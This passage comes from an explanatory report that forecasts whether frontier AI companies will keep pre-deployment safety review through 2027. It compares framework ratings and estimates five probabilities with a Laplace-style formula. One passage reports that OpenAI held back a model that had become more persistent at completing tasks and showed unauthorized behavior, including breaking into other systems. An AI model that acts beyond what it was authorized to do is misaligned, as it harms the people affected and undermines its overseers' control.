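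The nonprofit SaferAI rates only what companies promise in writing. In its December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave less credit for phrases like "we may consider" than for firm commitments, and published their reasoning for all 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and the median was 18%.

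This is the easiest of the three ratings to check, and SaferAI plans to keep its method fixed so that later scores are comparable. But it measures whether a company has made a promise, not whether the promise is good or the company keeps it. A company could earn a high score for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything. SaferAI disclosed that it also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

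All three ratings cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Any two of the December 2025 ratings put eight of the ten possible pairs of companies in the same order, and all three placed Anthropic first. They differed most on Meta. SaferAI ranked it just above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments, while the Future of Life Institute ranked it last of the five. AI Lab Watch, an older tracker that also counts safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

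The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's categories and some of its evidence to assess frameworks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be. Rankings also can't show whether the whole industry is getting worse, because the order might stay the same even if every company halved its testing time.

### When two indicators disagree

GPT-5.5 would count as a yes for outside testing and a no for tests before internal use. It had at least seven outside testers, but they finished only after wide internal use had begun.

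Outside review of GPT-5.5 was a fairly strong check on the public release but almost no check on internal use, a difference that averaging the two answers to 50% would hide. The Hugging Face attack three months later involved other OpenAI models, but only earlier testing could prevent that sort of harm.

One release can't show whether review is weakening, so it has to be compared with the next. If OpenAI's next model had fewer outside testers, only five, but all of them finished before wide internal use, the review would probably be better, because it would fix the more serious gap. The length of the access window would show whether testers finished earlier because they started sooner or because they had less time. If the median window fell from 15 days to 4, the earlier finish would be much less reassuring.

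## Turning the evidence into probabilities

The question of whether pre-deployment review will survive is too vague to forecast, because two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer. Five narrower questions cover much of it, and each should be answerable from public documents by December 31, 2027. They concern Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### Five questions

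A model counts here as a flagship if it meets the indicators' definition of a major release, which is scoring higher on Epoch AI's index than any earlier model from the same company. Only events after December 5, 2026 count.

| Short name | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing card | Does a company release a flagship and publish no dangerous-capability results for it within 30 days? | Company websites |
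| No outside test | Does a company release a flagship with no public record, by the end of 2027, that any outside organization tested it before release? | System cards, testers' reports |
| Short access | Do two companies report that the longest access any outside tester had to a flagship was under a week? | Future of Life Institute survey |
| Rivals cited | Does a company weaken a written safety requirement, with the new text or its explanation referring to what other developers do? | Archived frameworks, company statements |
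| Delay | Does a company say it is holding back a flagship because of its own testing, and keep it from the public for at least 14 more days? | Company announcements |

Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares what AI companies disclose about their models, could serve as a cross-check for the first two.

The indicator for outside testing counts only named testers, but the question here doesn't require names. Google didn't name the organizations that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reported that one of them had access for more than three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). It seems reasonable to count that model as externally tested.

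The delay question excludes delays that a government asks for, so GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't count. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the model reached the public about two weeks after OpenAI said it was working with the US government on the model's cyber risks.

A clearer example came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

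This is the sixth public case since 2025 in which testing delayed or restricted a release, and the first in which a model's conduct, rather than its dangerous abilities, clearly stopped a launch. The delay may have hurt OpenAI relatively little, since it launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol the next day. The timing also suited the company, whose president was about to attend the White House signing of the safety accord.

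Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI chose not to release the model at all, but either would count.

### From a count to a probability

The calculation starts with how often each event has happened. As with the café closures, a steady rate of $\lambda$ events a year gives a chance of $e^{-\lambda T}$ of going $T$ years without one, but here $\lambda$ is unknown. A gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ describes what a forecaster believes about $\lambda$ before looking at the record. Roughly, $a$ works like a number of imaginary past events and $b$ like a number of imaginary years of observation. After $k$ real events in $n$ company-years, the parameters become $a + k$ and $b + n$. Averaging over all the possible rates gives

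$$P(\text{no event in } T) = \left(\frac{b+n}{b+n+T}\right)^{a+k}$$

With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$ and four events in eight company-years, the chance that a company has no event in the next year is $(8/9)^{4.5}$, or 59%.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) derives this kind of formula to fix a problem with Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial as $(S+1)/(T+2)$ after $S$ successes in $T$ trials. When the rule is applied to a stretch of time, the estimate depends on the length chosen for each trial. After ten years without an earthquake, the rule gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade if a trial is a decade, and 52% if a trial is a year.

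If the answer must be the same in any unit of time, then $a = 0$. But for an event that has never happened, the formula then gives a probability of zero, so Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding one imaginary event, which means setting $a = 1$. The value used here, 0.5, is a compromise. The choice matters a great deal when there are no events to count, but very little when there are several (in the example, the three values give 62%, 59% and 55%).

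The rivals-cited question has the best record to count from. Four past changes would have qualified: Anthropic's in October 2024 and February 2026, Google DeepMind's in February 2025 and OpenAI's in April 2025. The five companies have had published frameworks for a combined 11.9 years. The formula gives a 70% chance that a given company will make no such change in a one-year period.

The forecast covers five companies for 391 days, so $T$ is 5.35 company-years. The chance of no event is $(11.9/17.25)^{4.5}$, or 19%, which leaves an 81% chance of at least one. Treating the average rate as certain would give 87%. The formula gives a lower figure because it allows for the true rate being much lower than four events suggest.

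The starting date of the count also matters. Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving out the first event if the count begins with it, because that event was bound to be in the sample. This count begins when each company published its first framework, so it includes all four changes.

The count of four may be too low because it doesn't include any changes in the newer frameworks from Google DeepMind and Meta. Each company links to its newer framework in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

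### Companies that copy one another

The formula treats each event as independent evidence about the rate, but companies read each other's frameworks. Google DeepMind made its precautions depend on its rivals four months after Anthropic did, and OpenAI did the same two months later. Nobody has shown that one change caused another, though each must have made the next easier to defend.

One of the three changes between October 2024 and April 2025 may have prompted the other two. If the three count as one event, the total falls from four to two, and the chance of another by the end of 2027 falls from 81% to 60%.

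Copying also makes the rate less certain. With four independent events, the middle 90% of plausible rates runs from 0.14 to 0.71 per company-year, a fivefold range. With two, it runs from 0.05 to 0.47, a nearly tenfold range.

Copying instead raises the probability of a yes on the short-access question, because a yes requires two companies to do the same thing. If one company cuts its testers' access to a few days and suffers no consequences, others are more likely to try it.

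### Starting counts for the other questions

Since January 2024, two flagship models have gone more than 30 days without a model or system card: GPT-4o, at 87 days, and Grok 4, at 42. Two cases in 14.6 company-years give a 54% chance of another. Google's 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro was too short to count. Grok 4.3 may be a third case, because the Future of Life Institute still relied on the Grok 4.1 card after Grok 4.3 came out, but that doesn't prove xAI published no card for Grok 4.3.

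The institute's last two reviews covered ten flagship models from the five companies. It found no mention of outside testing for Llama 4, and xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 didn't specify any. Two cases in the 7.1 company-years from January 2025 to June 3, 2026 give a 75% probability of another flagship release with no outside test.

**Short access.** In these two reviews, companies gave five answers to the institute's question about their longest access window, and none was less than a week. OpenAI reported two to three weeks both times. Google's answer fell from three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to two to three weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4 but didn't answer the next survey. The longer trend is also downward. miclchen calculates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that outsiders tested GPT-4o for about two and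 a half months before its launch.

For this question, the formula counts answers instead of company-years. The institute will probably publish three more editions by the end of 2027. None of the five answers so far reported less than a week, so the chance that a given company does so in at least one of the next three is $1 - (5/8)^{0.5}$, or 21%. The chance that OpenAI and Google both do so is 4% if they act independently, and 9% if copying doubles the second company's chance once the first has done it.

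**Delay.** Three flagships would have qualified since January 2025: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's gpt-oss wouldn't, because the company already had better models on sale. Three events in 9.6 company-years give a 79% chance. But OpenAI held back the two Astra models within two months of each other, while dealing with the same problem of models breaking into other systems. Counting them as one event lowers that to 67%.

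### Adjustments for law, prices and other industries

The past rate needs adjusting for what has changed. Each factor in the next table multiplies the expected rate of future events, which has the same effect in the formula as multiplying $T$. The percentages show the chance of a yes after each adjustment.

| Question | From the count | After copying | After law | After price pressure | After other industries |
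|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing card | 54% | 54% | 20% (×0.25) | 20% (×1) | 20% (×1) |
| No outside test | 75% | 75% | 35% (×0.25) | 40% (×1.2) | 43% (×1.1) |
| Short access | 4% | 9% | 4% (×0.6) | 5% (×1.2) | 6% (×1.1) |
| Rivals cited | 81% | 60% | 54% (×0.8) | 59% (×1.2) | 62% (×1.1) |
| Delay | 79% | 67% | 74% (×1.3) | 71% (×0.9) | 68% (×0.9) |

The factors for law are the largest and matter most to the first two questions. For missing cards, the main change is California's reporting duty, which the law firm ZwillGen says a system card can satisfy. No company has had a confirmed 30-day delay since the law took effect in January 2026. This is weak evidence by itself, because at the pace of 2024 and 2025 there would have been about a 40% chance of no such delays even without the law. The cut to a quarter rests mainly on the legal duty, which is easy to obey.

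The cut to the probability for outside testing is based on California's disclosure duty, the EU Code and the US testing agreements. xAI and Google joined those agreements in May 2026, according to X-Risk Daily's *Microsoft, Google and xAI grant US government pre-deployment access to AI models* (2026). The two labs that said nothing about outside testing were Meta and xAI, and Meta has since named several outside testers.

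A factor below one quarter would place too much trust in xAI. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI published its final safety framework in August 2025 and broke it almost immediately by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1.

The law has weaker effects on the other questions. The EU Code is vague about testing time. California requires companies to explain changes to their frameworks, which discourages them from weakening the frameworks but makes a company that does so more likely to mention its rivals. The factor for delays is above one because companies learned from the suspension of Fable 5 that the government might pull a model if they don't hold it back themselves.

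The factor for price pressure is mostly a guess. Price cuts can raise the cost of delay, but none of the dated weakenings came after the cuts began in July 2026, and OpenAI hasn't sped up releases in its main model line. The 20% increase in the rate reflects that weak evidence. The rate for missing cards isn't increased, because publishing a card costs little.

Among other industries, car inspections give a rough estimate of how much competition increases leniency. With each extra rival nearby, inspectors passed an additional one in 80 to one in 34 of the cars that should have failed. Each of the five AI companies has four close rivals, so the same rates would mean passing another 5% to 12% of deserved fails. Applying this to AI labs is a stretch, but it suggests a small factor for leniency, such as 1.1. The probability of publication gets no adjustment, because competition mostly harmed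 things customers couldn't see, and they can see whether a lab publishes. A more lenient review would also delay fewer flagship models, so the factor for delays is below one.

### The estimates

These are this reference's own estimates as of December 5, 2026, rounded to the nearest five points:

| Question | Probability | Range | What would raise it by ten points or more | What would lower it by ten points or more |
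|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing card | 20% | 10–40% | Proof that xAI published no dangerous-capability results for Grok 4.3 | A California fine for a late report |
| No outside test | 45% | 20–70% | The US testing center stops testing xAI's models | xAI's next card names an outside tester |
| Short access | 5% | 2–20% | OpenAI or Google reports less than a week in the next survey | Nothing, since it is already near zero |
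| Rivals cited | 50% | 35–70% | A rival sells a model with Critical hacking ability and weak safeguards | OpenAI's rewritten framework drops its competitor clause |
| Delay | 75% | 55–90% | Companies announce launch dates before testing ends, so outsiders can see delays | Companies keep their best models for internal use and stop announcing them |

Two estimates depart from the calculation. The table of adjustments puts the rivals-cited question at 62%, but companies have less left to weaken than in 2024 because four of the five already have a competitor clause or something like it. Cutting the rate by another 30% gives 51%. OpenAI could still make the answer yes by using its existing clause.

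The estimate for delays is higher than the calculated 68% because the rate seems to be rising. All three past cases came in 2026, and counting from January of that year gives 86%. Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models also makes a qualifying announcement more likely. The pause itself doesn't qualify because Anthropic announced it before the forecast period began.

The ranges come from varying the most debatable choice in each calculation. For missing cards and outside tests, that choice is how much law cuts the rate, and the ranges cover cuts of 40% to 90%. For rivals cited, the low end counts only Anthropic's 2026 change, the only one for which a company clearly cited its rivals' behavior as a reason. The high end counts all four changes as independent. For delays, the low end uses a record going back to 2024.

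The short-access estimate depends heavily on $a$. It is 6% when $a$ is 0.5, 21% when $a$ is 1, and 2% when $a$ is 0.25. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* argues that rules of this kind usually overestimate the chance of something that has never happened, which favors the lower values. A company with a very short window can leave the survey question blank, so a real decline could occur without a "yes" answer.

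None of the five questions directly tests whether safety review could still find a danger. The delay question comes closest, but a "no" answer would be hard to interpret.

### Other people's forecasts

The closest existing question is *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025), on the forecasting site Metaculus. It asks whether a company will skip outside tests of dangerous capabilities. In October 2025, 49 forecasters put the chance at 60% for 2029 alone. The estimate here is lower, at 45%, even though it covers a slightly longer period of about 13 months. One reason is that the Metaculus forecast predates xAI's agreement with the US government. The question's wording, "any frontier model", might also cover companies outside the five.

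Metaculus forecasters also doubted that the US government would take over safety review. On the same date, they gave a 25% chance of a federal mandate for safety checks before January 20, 2029, and a 10% chance of a formal government veto over releases before 2028. If they are right, American companies will face little federal pressure on review beyond voluntary agreements and occasional emergencies such as the Fable suspension.

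Forecasters on another Metaculus question gave Google DeepMind a 20% chance and xAI a 3% chance of having their models evaluated for dangerous behavior before 2026. Both companies told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that outsiders had tested their models, so the low numbers probably reflect the question's strict wording rather than a belief that no testing would happen. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that forecasting sites cover few questions and that people constantly try to exploit how a question resolves.

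The most careful survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers government action. Its median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, and 50% by 2030, that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The survey closed on June 10, 2026, two days before the government suspended Fable 5. The institute decided that the suspension didn't count because the model had already been released.

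Some of the experts who expected later action argued that voluntary restraint by companies replaces government restrictions. If so, governments would impose fewer delays when companies delayed more on their own, and a yes on the delay question might partly reflect regulators holding off.

*Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, stood at 20% in June 2026. It covers delays or withdrawals by the end of the year because of US government demands. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request later that month, which arguably meets the market's loose criteria. The price was probably too low, but hardly anyone had traded in the market, so it is weak evidence of what informed people believed.

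AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Alexander, so anyone could get a cheap second opinion on all five questions here. It would be more useful to ask each question twice, once assuming that flagship prices halve in 2027 and once assuming that they don't. The difference between the answers would measure how much the forecaster thinks price competition matters. But Alexander says AI has yet to prove it can make conditional forecasts like these well.

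### Scoring the answers

The Brier score measures how close a probability came to what happened, and lower scores are better. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a yes is 1 and a no is 0. A forecast of 75% scores $(0.75 - 1)^2 = 0.0625$ if the answer is yes and $(0.75 - 0)^2 = 0.5625$ if it is no. The score for a set of questions is the average of the scores for each question.

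Forecasters do best under this rule by giving their real beliefs. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance expects to score 0.16 by saying so. If they round down to zero to sound confident, they expect a worse score of 0.20.

Suppose that by the end of 2027 a company has released a flagship without an outside test, a company has cited its rivals when weakening a requirement, and a company has delayed a flagship, but the answers to the other two questions are no. The estimates here would then score 0.13, where lower is better. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so forecasts that score higher than that add nothing.

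Five questions are too few to separate skill from luck. If all five estimates were exactly right and the outcomes were independent, the expected score would be 0.18, but there would be about a one-in-six chance of scoring worse than 0.25. The outcomes also won't be fully independent, because the same few companies and political climate affect all of them. Forecasters could learn more by repeating the questions word for word each year and adding up the scores.
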